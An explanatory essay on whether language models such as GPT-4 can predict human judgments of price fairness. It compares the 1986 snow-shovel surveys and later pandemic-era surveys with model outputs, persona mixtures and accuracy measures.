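# Language models as predictors of human price-fairness judgments

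## The 1986 price-fairness surveys and how a model's answers are compared with them

Price fairness is people's judgment of whether a seller can decently charge a given price, apart from whether the price is legal or anyone will pay it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, measured it by reading vignettes (short descriptions of situations) to people over the telephone and asking them to judge whether what happened was fair. In the first vignette, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people who heard it, 82 per cent called the increase unfair.

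A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, can answer the same question from the same set of options. If its answers track those of people, a company could use a model to learn which price increases its customers will resent before any of them sees the price. Whether a model can predict how people judged the snow shovel price increase depends on what the surveys measured and what counts as a correct prediction.

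### What the surveys asked

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler wanted to find the rules the public uses to judge firms that set prices, rents and wages. Between May 1984 and July 1985, interviewers telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver in the evening, equal numbers of men and women, and talked to each for about ten minutes. Respondents rated the action in each vignette as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. Each person was asked at most five fairness questions, and each vignette went to between 94 and 195 people.

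Kahneman and colleagues calculated the share of respondents who judged an action unfair by adding the two unfavourable answers together. With 107 respondents, the 82 per cent for the shovels is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the survey cannot show whether a model that predicts 77 per cent is more accurate than one that predicts 87. The figures also measure only opinion. In the article, "It is fair" is shorthand for "a substantial majority of the population studied thinks it fair", and that population lived in two Canadian cities in the mid-1980s.

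Eight of the vignettes, including two contrasting pairs, give the pattern:

| Vignette | Respondents | Share unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Store raises snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm | 107 | 82% |
| Grocer pays 30 cents more per head of lettuce in a local shortage and charges 30 cents more | 101 | 21% |
| Car dealer, short of a popular model, moves from list price to $200 above it | 130 | 71% |
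| Car dealer, short of a popular model, withdraws a $200 discount and sells at list price | 123 | 42% |
| Store auctions its last Cabbage Patch doll a week before Christmas | 101 | 74% |
| Company with a small profit cuts pay by 7% in a recession without inflation | 125 | 62% |
| Company with a small profit raises pay by 5% in a recession with 12% inflation | 129 | 22% |
| Factory saves $20 on the cost of each table and keeps its price at $200 | 100 | 47% |

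Different people heard the two versions in each pair, because comparing two cases can bring out a distinction too weak to affect anyone who considers one case alone. A companion article, *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986), reports a survey about a seller of tables whose costs had fallen, either because supplies had become cheaper or because the seller had found a more efficient way of working. Separate groups judged the two cases much alike. When the same people judged both in succession, 67 per cent named the same fair price twice, but 62 per cent of the rest wanted a lower price after the fall in supply costs. Customers usually meet one price at a time, so the separate groups' answers are the better guide to what customers will object to.

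### Dual entitlement

Shovels and lettuce both ran short and sold for more, but only the grocer's costs had gone up. The three researchers started from the hypothesis that a fair price equals cost plus the usual markup, but they dropped it because it fails when costs fall. In the companion survey, which gathered 975 responses in Toronto, the seller of a $150 table saves $20 on each one. When the saving came from cheaper supplies, between 19 and 34 per cent of respondents, depending on the kind of seller, named a fair price of $130 or less, as cost-plus pricing requires. Between 47 and 63 per cent said that fairness required no change in price. Opinion was almost evenly divided on the factory in the table above, which also kept its saving.

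Both results fit a rule that Kahneman and colleagues named dual entitlement, under which buyers are entitled to the terms they are used to and sellers to their usual profit. People judge a new price against the earlier or customary price and terms, called the reference transaction. A seller whose usual profit is under threat may protect it at the buyer's expense, but may not push profit above the usual level by imposing a loss on the buyer. About half the public think a seller may keep a windfall that costs the buyer nothing.

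A price breaks the rule when the buyer's loss and the seller's gain are both above zero. The buyer's loss is the new price minus the reference price, and the seller's gain is that difference minus the change in the seller's costs. The shovel price breaks the rule because the buyer loses $5 and the seller gains $5. The other two prices do not, since the lettuce buyer loses 30 cents but the grocer gains nothing, and the factory gains $20 on its tables but the buyer loses nothing.

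The subtraction needs a reference price, and the car dealer question shows how much people's choice of reference affects their judgments. Buyers pay $200 more than before in both versions. The increase is clearly a loss to them if the dealer had been selling at list price. If the dealer had been selling at a discount, respondents can take the list price as the reference and see the increase as the end of the discount. The share who called it unfair was 29 points lower in that version. The same reasoning applies to pay, where workers' purchasing power falls by roughly 7 per cent in both versions but only one version cuts their pay in dollars. The doll auction isolates the effect of the seller's gain. When the interviewers added that the proceeds would go to UNICEF, the share who called the auction unfair fell from 74 to 21 per cent, although the winning bidder presumably paid as much as before.

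The two subtractions don't fully explain some judgments. In the surveys, 79 per cent thought it unfair for a grocer to charge more for peanut butter already in stock when the wholesale price rises; people attach a cost to the particular jar, whatever it would cost to replace. And 91 per cent thought it unfair for a landlord to ask for an extra $40 a month after learning that the tenant has taken a job close to the house and is unlikely to move. People object more to a price increase that exploits one person's dependence than to one that follows a general shortage. The size of the difference hardly mattered in one case, where a grocery chain charged more in a town where it had no competitor. Disapproval was about the same at 5, 10 and 15 per cent.

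Dual entitlement can also be applied to a newer case. *Pricing Fairness in a Pandemic* (Friedman and Toubia, 2022) describes a yoga studio that can no longer teach indoors in 2020 and keeps its price per class. In one version, the studio moves online, customers value each class $5 less, and costs stay the same. The buyer's loss and the seller's gain are both zero, so the price is acceptable under the rule. In the other version, the studio teaches outdoors, customers value the class as much as before, and costs fall by $5 per customer. The seller gains $5 without charging anyone more, so the price is again acceptable. If either version drew complaints, it should be the second, since the seller gains only in that one.

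The 344 people who judged one version or the other, recruited from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated the outdoor classes as fairer, the opposite of what dual entitlement as it stands predicts. On a nine-point scale with "completely fair" at the top, the online classes averaged 5.95 and the outdoor classes 6.57, a small difference of about 0.28 of a standard deviation. Both averages are on the fair side of the midpoint, so the rule is right that people find both prices fair. Friedman and Toubia propose that buyers also feel entitled to their usual surplus, the value of the thing minus its price. That seems a sensible repair, and it shows that a model that has only learned the 1986 rule from its training text would miss things that people notice.

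The 1986 percentages may also change as norms change. People accept the reference transaction because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just, and Kahneman and colleagues expected that terms that seem unfair at first could eventually become the new reference. In their example, charging above list price for a popular car model could become the norm and stop seeming unfair if the practice spread slowly from dealer to dealer.

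### How a language model answers a vignette

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It reads a prompt supplied by a researcher, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For the shovel question, the prompt contains the vignette, the four answers and a request to choose one. The temperature setting controls how much the answers vary when a researcher repeats the same prompt. The program almost always takes the most probable token at temperature zero, and draws tokens in proportion to their computed probabilities at temperature one. A researcher can run the prompt a hundred times at temperature one and count the answers to get the model's share unfair.

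Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) used this method with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. Before the vignette, they placed a persona, a description that tells the model whom to answer as (for instance, "You are a socialist"). They collected 100 answers for each combination of persona and price, and in about half of the combinations all 100 were identical. A hundred runs of one prompt are a poor substitute for a hundred people because the runs measure how strongly one model's probabilities favour one answer, which may be unrelated to how much people disagree. Personas are an attempt to reproduce that disagreement.

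Researchers can also skip the sampling and read the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, or ask it what percentage of people would choose each one. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, used both methods to compare 45 models with human answers from 20 datasets. They read the probabilities for base models, which have learned only to continue text. They asked instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, for percentages, because these models' stated percentages were consistently closer to the human shares. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that asking about the whole distribution has a similar advantage over asking for single answers.

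The same model can produce different shares of "unfair" answers to the snow-shovel question, depending on the method. Research reviewed in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that the probabilities of an instruction-tuned model's first token often disagree with the answer it then writes, and that language models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labelling of the options. The 1986 questionnaire listed "completely fair" first, while the prompt of Horton and colleagues listed "very unfair" first. No respondent in 1986 heard both halves of a contrasting pair, so a faithful test needs a fresh prompt for each half.

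### Five senses in which a model can match people

The easiest test for a model is matching the majority verdict, which means that most of its answers fall on the same side, acceptable or unfair, as most human answers. A model that rates every price change as unfair passes this test on the shovel vignette alone. On the eight vignettes in the table above, the same model would be right four times, which is no better than chance. A useful test therefore has to include price increases that people accept.

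Comparing the share of people who call a price unfair, in percentage points, is stricter than comparing majority verdicts. The majority verdict is the same whether 55 or 95 per cent of people call a price unfair, but a seller would want to know the difference.

A model can also be compared with the survey on the effect of changing one feature. In the car dealer's two versions, 71 and 42 per cent of respondents answered "unfair", an effect of 29 points. Suppose one model returns 90 and 61. It matches the effect exactly but overstates both shares by 19 points and gets the majority wrong on the withdrawn discount. If another model returns 65 and 48, both majorities are right and both shares are within 6 points, but the effect is only 17. The survey's estimate of the effect is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so 17 is at the edge of that range. Effects may be the more promising target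 for models. *Probable but Not Valid* cites work in which language models predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did.

A fourth comparison looks at the spread of answers over all the options. The distribution gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of answer percentages:

distribution gap = ½ × (|h₁ − m₁| + |h₂ − m₂| + … + |hₖ − mₖ|)

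Here h₁ to hₖ are the human percentages for the k answer options and m₁ to mₖ are the model's. Zero means the two sets are identical, and 100 means they do not overlap. Statisticians call this measure total variation distance.

The companion article gives all four percentages for a vignette in which a photocopying shop cuts an employee's wage from $9 to $7 an hour because unemployment has made cheaper workers available. The percentages, from completely fair to very unfair, are 4, 13, 34 and 49, so the share unfair is 83. A model with answers of 0, 17, 83 and 0 would have the right majority and exactly the right share unfair. But it would have no answers at either extreme, while about half of the respondents found the wage cut very unfair. The differences for the four answers are 4, 4, 49 and 49, which sum to 106, so the distribution gap is 53.

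The imaginary model's gap of 53 is larger than the gap of 33 that would result from putting 25 per cent on each answer. Hu and colleagues give a model 100 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than this equal split. In its simplest form, for a single question, the imaginary model's score would be about minus 61. Of the 45 real models, the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.80, and ten scored below zero. A weakness of the gap is that it ignores the order of the answers, so a shift from "very unfair" to "somewhat unfair" (the companion article's label for the third answer) counts as much as a shift to "completely fair". The earth mover's distance, which several researchers prefer, counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move. By that measure the imaginary model is 0.53 steps from the public and the equal split is 0.78, so the imaginary model is the closer of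 the two.

The imaginary model's fault is common in real models. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found under-dispersion, meaning that simulated answers vary less than the human answers they stand for. Instruction tuning appears to be part of the cause. Hu and colleagues found that it improves predictions where people largely agree and worsens them where people are divided. If the same is true of price fairness, answers to the snow-shovel question should be easier to predict than answers about the factory that keeps its saving.

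A model can predict how answers change between conditions and still get their distribution wrong, as a study of shopping shows. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an unpublished 2010 experiment in which Koreans chose instant noodles under 12 promotions. The data are unlikely to have been in a model's training set. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted how the number of packs people would buy varied between promotions better than any other model, with a correlation of 0.77. Yet its distributions were on average 1.47 packs away from the human ones, while a predictor that ignored the promotions and repeated the overall human distribution each time was only 0.64 away. The researchers also constructed a predictor that always named the most popular brand in each condition, and it matched the brand shares less well than a predictor that repeated the overall shares for every condition.

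The opposite failure is also possible. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used six methods to simulate a South Korean survey of 1,466 people about COVID-19 misinformation. One method showed the model a few real respondents' answers and then asked for a new respondent's complete set at once. It ranked second at reproducing how well people as a group told true claims from false ones, but last at reproducing how that ability correlated with age, education, attitudes and other characteristics.

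The fifth sense concerns particular individuals: whether the people who object most strongly are the ones for whom the model predicts the strongest objection. Testing this requires each person's own answers and a prediction for that same person, so the published 1986 percentages are not enough. The prediction usually comes from a digital twin, a language model prompted with one real person's earlier survey answers to predict that person's next ones. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared such twins with their human counterparts on 164 outcomes. It measured accuracy as one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation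 between twins' and people's answers, calculated across people for each outcome, averaged 0.197. A model can be close to nearly everyone's answer by giving nearly everyone a middling one, but such predictions are almost no help in identifying who will object most strongly.

A model that predicts individual answers well does not necessarily match the overall distribution of answers. Among the language models in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), Claude had the smallest error for individual respondents, while GPT came closest on several measures of the overall distribution. GPT's answers also varied the most, but their average and the shape of their distribution still differed from those of the human answers.

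## The snow-shovel question asked again in 2020

All of these comparisons measure a model's answer against a human one, but human answers have differed between surveys. In May 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, three American legal scholars asked adults in the United States the snow-shovel question with the 1986 wording, prices and answer options. Fewer than half called the increase from $15 to $20 unfair, compared with 82 per cent in the original survey. A model that predicted 45 per cent would be roughly right about the 2020 respondents but badly wrong about the original ones.

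### What the 2020 survey asked

Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley (2021), in *Price Gouging in a Pandemic*, recruited 656 people on the paid-task website Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 61 to 69. Each person in one group of 65 judged three versions of the hardware-store question, shown in random order, in which the store kept the price of shovels at $15, raised it to $20 or raised it to $50. Three other groups judged a $3 bottle of hand sanitizer, a $15 pack of five bottles and a $3 ice scraper, with the price unchanged, raised by a third or more than tripled.

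After each version, people rated the seller on the 1986 scale and chose what the authorities should do, from nothing to a fine and a year in jail for the owner.

The other six groups, 402 people in all, judged the three sanitizer prices and then two further situations that differed from group to group. Together with the first sanitizer group this gives 467 answers to the same three questions, the firmest figures in the survey:

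| Answer | Stays at $3 | Raised to $4 | Raised to $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely fair | 83.1% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Acceptable | 12.4% | 45.4% | 9.4% |
| Unfair | 3.4% | 34.9% | 24.4% |
| Very unfair | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.5% |
| Share unfair | 4.5% | 42.6% | 85.9% |

The supermarket had to more than triple its price to draw as much disapproval as Kahneman and colleagues found for a $5 increase on a shovel. Most opinions of the $4 bottle were mild (middle column). Four in five people chose one of the two middle answers, so a small change of mood could make many of them switch between acceptable and unfair.

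Fairness ratings did not differ detectably among the four products. People rated a $1 increase on a $3 bottle about the same as a $5 increase on a $15 shovel, which suggests that they judged the increase as a proportion of the original price. Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley draw the same main conclusions in the published version of the study, *The Price of Fairness* (2023).

### Seeing the larger increase first

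People who had already seen the price more than triple found the smaller increase easier to accept. Depending on the product, 50 to 67 per cent called the smaller increase unfair when they saw it before the larger one, compared with 16 to 41 per cent when they saw it afterwards. The $50 price for a shovel seems to have made $20 look moderate, rather than making people more critical of whatever the store did next. People who saw the smaller increase first were also slightly more likely to call the larger one "very unfair".

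Among respondents who saw the $20 shovel price before the $50 price, 62 per cent judged the $20 price unfair. This is the figure to compare with the 82 per cent from Toronto and Vancouver, where nobody heard about a $50 shovel. It is also the right figure to compare with the answers of a model given the vignette in a fresh prompt.

The 62 per cent figure comes from very few people, though. The group had 65 members and the order was random, so only about 32 can have seen the prices in that sequence, and the margin of error is about 17 points either way. Buccafusco and colleagues report that the remaining 20-point difference from 1986 is statistically significant, with a t-statistic of 10.32. A simple comparison of two percentages from groups of about 32 and 107 gives a test statistic of a little over 2, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but leaves the size of the difference very uncertain.

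### Necessities, reasons and auctions

Everyone in one group judged both sanitizer and potato chips, at the same prices. The researchers had expected people to be angrier about a health necessity in a pandemic than about a snack, but they found no difference, even though judging both products should have made a distinction easier to notice. Perhaps people feared that food would run short too, or the crisis made every price increase look bad.

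When the price more than tripled, people wanted harsher penalties for the seller of sanitizer than for the seller of shovels or ice scrapers, although they rated the increases as equally unfair. A fairness rating evidently doesn't measure everything people feel about a price, so even a model that predicted the rating perfectly would leave some of it out.

The reason for an increase mattered far more than the product. The share of people who called the $4 bottle unfair fell below one fifth when the supermarket put up a sign promising that all profits from its higher prices would pay for leave for workers affected by Covid-19. Dual entitlement accounts for both this result and the 1986 one for the UNICEF doll auction, because in each case the buyer pays more but the store doesn't keep the extra money. When the store both made the promise and apologized, people judged even the $10 bottle about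 as leniently as a $4 bottle sold without explanation.

An apology alone had no measurable effect at the $4 price and helped somewhat at the $10 price. The researchers point out that the comparison slightly favors reasons over apologies, because they tested a bland apology for the inconvenience against an unusually generous reason.

Another group of 67 judged two ways of distributing the sanitizer without raising the shelf price. All but two found a limit of one bottle per customer fair. Fewer than a fifth found it fair for the supermarket to clear its shelves and sell the remaining bottles to the highest bidder online, and the auction's average rating was almost identical to that of the $10 price. Most people had also judged the doll auction unfair in 1986. The products differ, but there is no sign here that people had become more accepting of auctions, even though they apparently tolerated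 an ordinary price increase more than before.

The law, like the 1986 figures, is a poor guide to these opinions. About three fifths of respondents wanted the authorities to do nothing about the $4 bottle, although American states that set a numerical limit on emergency price increases typically set it at 10 to 25 per cent, below the 33 per cent in the vignette. Many of those laws apply only to businesses, but respondents were if anything harder on a local resident who bought up the supermarket's sanitizer and sold it from a truck for $4.

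### What people hear about the consequences

A much larger survey in 2021 found far less tolerance for price increases. For *Is the Price Right?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022) questioned 3,782 people in the United States and 3,830 in Canada. Each respondent read about a sudden rise in demand for a drug, a home treadmill, hand sanitizer or hand moisturizer. In one version the company raised its price, and in the other a public authority capped it. Only 20.7 per cent accepted the unregulated increase when the scenario left out its wider economic effects.

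Other respondents also read that higher prices might attract new suppliers and so bring prices down later, or might draw stock from places with plenty to places with a shortage, and that a cap would prevent both. Acceptance of the unregulated price rose 23 points to 43.5 per cent, still short of a majority. These consequences all favour letting the price rise, so the gain shows how people respond to a good case for an increase. People who also heard the case for the cap might respond less.

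The effect seems to reflect more than inattention. In December 2021, Elias and colleagues invited the same respondents back, and 38 per cent took part. Those who had read the bare scenario in May now read the version with the trade-offs, and their acceptance rose too. The researchers also offered an extra dollar to anyone who would let them donate a dollar to an organisation that campaigns against price controls. People who had preferred price caps were 25 per cent more likely to refuse, which is some evidence that they meant their answers.

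The survey of thousands found the strongest opposition for health products, but Buccafusco and colleagues had found no difference between sanitizer and potato chips in a group of 67. The larger survey is better evidence on this point because it can detect differences that the smaller one cannot.

When rising production costs contributed to the higher price, acceptance rose by only 4.7 percentage points. In 1986, the share of people who judged the price increase unfair was 61 points higher for the shovels than for the lettuce, where the grocer's costs explained the whole increase. The effect was probably smaller in the 2021 scenarios because costs caused only part of the increase, and under dual entitlement only that part is fair.

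### Reasons for keeping or cutting a price

An unchanged price can also seem less fair when costs have fallen. In one of ten experiments that Friedman and Toubia ran between May and September 2020, 545 people judged a university that had moved its classes online. On the same nine-point scale, they rated keeping tuition unchanged at 5.30 on average when the university's costs were also unchanged, and at 4.46 when some of them had fallen. The second average is just below the midpoint and resembles the divided opinion in 1986 about the factory that kept the saving when its tables became cheaper to make.

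People rated the university more favourably when it cut tuition by 5 per cent to pass on savings (6.91) than when the cut was to make up for the move online (6.00). Only the first version mentioned any savings, so the two differed in their facts as well as in the reason given. A later experiment told all 611 participants that classes were less desirable, that some costs had fallen and that the cut equalled the saving, and varied only the university's stated reason. The average ratings were 6.46 for making up for the online classes, 6.91 for passing on savings and 7.10 for both reasons together.

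Dual entitlement does not explain this, since a 5 per cent cut is equally generous whatever the university calls it. People seem to give the university credit for sharing money it could have kept, and less credit for the same sum when it looks like compensation it owed. The effect is modest, and in one repetition it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The type of cost also affects how people judge a price increase. Friedman and Toubia found that people accept an increase for hygiene more readily when the cost is direct, such as extra cleaners for a hotel's rooms, than when it is indirect, as when the hotel leaves rooms empty and each guest has to cover more of the overheads, though both are real costs to the hotel. If a description of a price increase mentions only "higher costs", the person or model reading it lacks information that people use to judge the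 increase.

### Prices that depend on the buyer

Online stores can quote customers a higher price based on the computer they are using, which no shop could do in 1985. The closest case in the original surveys is a landlord who asks for more rent from a tenant he knows is unlikely to move. Online stores can use what they know about a customer in the same way, but on a far larger scale.

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *Does everyone have a price?*, asked representative samples of Dutch adults in April and November 2016 about online stores charging different people different prices for the same product. More than 80 per cent of the 1,233 people in the first survey found this unfair to some degree, and 72 per cent leaned towards a ban. When asked about a discount based on a customer's online behaviour, about 65 per cent still found it unacceptable. That share was almost the same whether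 the discount went to the respondent or to other people, so plain self-interest is a poor explanation for the dislike.

The second survey presented 1,202 people with fifteen pricing practices, old and new, and a seven-point scale of acceptability. The researchers subtracted the share who chose one of the two lowest points from the share who chose one of the two highest. A selection of the results:

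| Practice | Net acceptability |
|---|---|
| Supermarket discount for holders of a loyalty card | +32 |
| Student discount | +27 |
| Market vendor asks less from people who look poor | −22 |
| Holiday cottages dearer in school holidays | −25 |
| Umbrellas dearer when it rains, almost sold out | −44 |
| Umbrellas dearer when it rains, plenty left | −47 |
| Supermarket dearer in a street with very high rents | −48 |
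| Airline raises price when seats are almost sold out | −56 |
| Hotel site charges Apple users more | −75 |

Charging Apple users more for hotels ranked last of the fifteen practices. About 77 per cent of people gave it one of the two lowest ratings, and 2 per cent gave it one of the two highest. Loyalty cards ranked first, even though they can also let a store know its customers in detail and lead to different prices for different people. Wording explains part of the difference, since people liked practices described as discounts better than those described as higher prices. People may also mind less when they can choose to join a scheme, but the researchers found exceptions to every explanation they tried.

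The umbrella question is the Dutch equivalent of the snow-shovel question, and most people thought the price increase was unfair. Whether the shop was about to run out made almost no difference to their answers, although economists see a shortage as the main justification for a higher price.

The supermarket in the expensive street is harder to explain with dual entitlement. Its higher prices reflect higher costs, so they should be acceptable under the rule. But the question describes a lasting difference between two branches, while the 1986 vignettes mostly describe changes over time. Customers who take the cheaper branch as their reference will see the higher prices as a loss, and they may not accept the other branch's rent as a good reason for it.

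### Why fewer people objected in 2020

The 1986 and 2020 surveys differ in country, period, the way people answered, and the other questions asked around the shovel question. Buccafusco and colleagues can isolate the effect of only the last difference, because they randomized the order of the prices. Counting only people who saw the $20 price before the $50 one raises the share of "unfair" answers from under half to 62 per cent. That removes more than a third of the gap between the surveys and leaves 20 points to be explained by the other differences.

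The respondents' country looks like a weak explanation. Elias and colleagues expected Canadians to be less tolerant of free pricing than Americans because the state plays a larger role in Canada, but they found no meaningful difference. Their comparison dates from 2021, so the two countries may still have differed in the 1980s.

Buccafusco and colleagues suggest that online auctions and surge pricing (higher fares when demand is high) may have accustomed people to prices that move with demand, as Kahneman and colleagues had expected. There is reason for doubt, because people can get used to a practice, and even plan around it, without coming to think it fair. Airlines have raised prices on nearly full flights for decades, yet Dutch respondents still strongly disliked this in 2016. Respondents to the 2020 survey were also hostile to auctions.

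Months of empty shelves might also have made people more willing to accept higher prices as a way to ration scarce goods. In the first four groups of the 2020 survey, people who saw the outbreak as a major local threat were less likely to call a price increase unfair, but the pattern did not appear among the 402 people in the other six groups. Elias and colleagues found that setting a scenario in a pandemic had no effect, though reading about a pandemic is a much weaker experience than living through the first weeks of one.

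The remaining possible explanations for the difference from 1986 are the sample and the way people answered. In 1986 people spoke to an interviewer by telephone at home, while in 2020 they were paid to complete an online form, which took them less than four minutes on average. People may express more disapproval to a live listener. The 2020 sample was also young for a survey of adults. Its average age of 37.4 is close to the American median, but that median includes children. Older people in the Dutch survey were less accepting of the fifteen practices, which would suggest that a young sample is too lenient, but age had no detectable effect on the fairness ratings in the 2020 survey. Buccafusco and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and method could have produced the difference, but add that the 1986 sample of people who answered their telephones in the evening could have done so too.

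The other surveys show that neither a recent date nor the absence of an interviewer is enough to make people tolerant of price increases. Respondents in the 2021 survey filled in the questionnaire themselves, and about four in five did not accept an unregulated price increase when they read nothing about its economic effects. However, they were offered a price cap as an alternative, and respondents in the 2020 survey were not. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Personalised Pricing*, report that Dutch respondents gave nearly the same answers whether the question used "acceptable" or "fair", so that choice of word probably matters less than the alternatives offered.

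To find out how much of the remaining 20-point gap comes from the survey method, researchers would have to randomly assign half of a sample to answer the shovel vignette by telephone and the other half to answer it on a screen. Until then, 82 and 62 per cent are both defensible targets for a model, each for a different group of people and a different way of asking.

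## GPT-4 answers the snow-shovel question

Horton and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the snow-shovel question as a socialist, a leftist, a liberal, a moderate, a conservative and a libertarian. Its answer depended heavily on which of these the prompt named, so the experiment produced no single percentage to compare with either 82% or 62%. Calculating one figure for "the public" would require first deciding what share of the public each group makes up.

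The three economists disclose that Horton advises the AI company Anthropic on economics and that all three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the code and documentation for their simulations. The code is public, so other researchers can rerun the experiment for a few dollars. The current version, revised in February 2026, is a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, which does not peer-review its working papers.

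### The GPT-3 draft of 2023

The paper by Horton and colleagues began in 2023 as a draft that Horton wrote alone. He used text-davinci-003, the most capable of the GPT-3 models he tried, and the draft's experiments cost about $50 in total. Each prompt gave the model a political identity and then the 1986 vignette with a new price of $16, $20, $40 or $100. The store "raises" the price in half of the prompts and "changes" it in the other half.

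Only the moderate and libertarian personas found $20 acceptable. No persona accepted $40, and at $100 the liberal persona's answer moved from "unfair" to "very unfair". The conservative persona called every price unfair, even $16. Horton could not tell whether this reflected something about real conservatives or only the less political meanings of the word "conservative". The choice of verb affected only the socialist persona's answer at $20, which was "very unfair" when the store "raises" the price and "unfair" when it "changes" it.

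Horton made a rough comparison with people. In a Gallup poll, about 37 per cent of Americans called themselves moderate in 2021, so at most 63 per cent of a simulated American public would object to the $20 shovel. He noted that this was below the 82 per cent who objected in 1986 and suggested that inflation had made the price seem less unfair, since a popular shovel cost $37.61 on Amazon in December 2022. That explanation is weak because the vignette itself gives $15 as the usual price, and the increase is still a third of it.

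The figure of 63 almost exactly matches the 2020 survey's result for people who saw the $20 price before the $50 one. The match seems to be a coincidence, because it depends on the conservative persona objecting to every increase, and GPT-4 gave the opposite result.

### GPT-4 with six political views

For the later version, Horton and colleagues combined six personas with the same four prices and collected 100 answers to each of the 24 combinations at temperature one. The left-leaning personas rated the $20 price unfair or very unfair every time. The conservative and libertarian personas were far more lenient. Even at $100, nearly seven times the old price, only a few of the conservative answers were unfavourable.

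On a scale from 1 ("very unfair") to 4 ("completely fair"), the ratings averaged across the four prices were 1.25 for socialists, 1.30 for leftists, 1.95 for liberals, 2.69 for moderates, 2.99 for conservatives and 3.55 for libertarians. The persona alone accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and the price alone for 4 per cent.

Real conservatives are probably not so tolerant. In the 2020 survey, 86 per cent of people objected when a supermarket a little more than tripled the price of hand sanitizer, and ratings did not differ detectably between sanitizer and shovels. If conservatives generally accepted increases of that size, they could have made up no more than about a seventh of the respondents. Gallup found about as many conservatives as moderates among Americans. The paid online respondents may have been less conservative than the country, but the difference would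 have to be very large to explain the result.

The change from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is also a reason to be cautious about personas. The conservative persona went from rejecting a $16 shovel to mostly accepting a $100 one. The later experiment also reversed the order of the answers, so we can't tell whether the new model or the new order caused the shift.

Every condition included a persona, though a company would probably try the question without one first. The experiment also had no condition in which the price stayed at $15, so it provides no baseline for GPT-4's ratings.

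### How one set of answers can match any survey

The 1986 article does not report the respondents' politics. Horton and colleagues suggest that residents of Toronto and Vancouver may have leaned left, which would fit the high share of unfavourable answers, but they call this speculative. The missing information matters because the share unfair in a simulated population is a weighted average:

share unfair = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₆u₆

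Here w₁ to w₆ are the proportions of the six personas in the population, which add up to 1, and u₁ to u₆ are the percentages of each persona's answers that are unfavourable.

At $20, GPT-4's answers are close to a split in which the three left-leaning personas always answer "unfair" and the other three never do. Under that split, a population that is 82% left-leaning reproduces the 1986 result exactly, and one that is 62% left-leaning reproduces the result for the 2020 respondents who saw the $20 price first. The model's answers are the same in both cases, and only the researcher's assumption about the population differs. Because the personas are so one-sided, a researcher could match any survey result by choosing the right mixture of them.

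Taking the share of each political group from an outside poll removes the freedom to choose it. If conservatives were about as numerous as moderates, roughly a quarter of Americans were left of centre. A straight line fitted to GPT-4's ratings gives the moderate persona a rating of 2.83 for the $20 shovel, close to "acceptable", so most of its answers must have been favourable. On this rough estimate, between a quarter and a third of a simulated American public would object to the $20 price. That is about half the share who objected in the 2020 survey. Combining the same poll with GPT-3's answers gave a figure of up to 63 per cent.

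A company that tests its own prices could easily be tempted to add libertarians to the mixture, because with enough of them the simulated respondents will approve of almost anything. Horton and colleagues worry about a similar problem, in which researchers try many prompts and report only the ones that give the result they want. They recommend publishing all code and showing results for many versions of a prompt. It would also help if the company settled on the mixture before seeing any answers.

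Testing a mixture on several vignettes at once would make it much easier to refute. The 1986 respondents came from the same two cities for every vignette, so the same proportions of personas should fit both the snow shovels and the lettuce, whose price only 21 per cent called unfair. Suppose the left-leaning personas objected to the lettuce price half the time and the others never did. The mixture that gives 82 per cent for the shovels would then give 41 per cent for the lettuce. Reducing the share of left-leaning personas enough to match the lettuce figure would make the shovel figure too low, so no mixture of these personas could match both.

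### Calibrating a mixture on one task and testing it on another

Horton and colleagues tested a remedy on dictator games, in which one player decides how much money both players get. For example, the player might either keep 600 and leave the other 400, or keep 300 and leave 700. The researchers took six such games from a 2002 experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek. Without personas, the models' choices were quite different from people's, even though the published results were almost certainly in their training text.

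The researchers then wrote three personas based on economic theory: a player who cares only about fairness between the players, one who cares only about the total payoff and one who cares only about their own payoff. For each model, they calculated the mixture of personas whose combined choices came closest to the human ones. The best mixture for GPT-4o was 53 per cent selfish players, 37 per cent who maximised the total and 10 per cent who wanted fairness. The best mixtures for the other three models contained no fairness-minded players.

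The test used two-stage games in which the first player either accepts a fixed division or lets the second player choose between two others. The researchers drew 100 simulated players for each model in the proportions they had already found. The mean squared error, the average squared difference between the simulated and human shares, fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with them.

The square roots of these numbers give a typical error of about 43 percentage points without personas and about 31 with them. The personas clearly reduced the error on games the mixture had not been fitted to, but 31 points is still more than the difference between the 1986 and 2020 results for the snow shovel.

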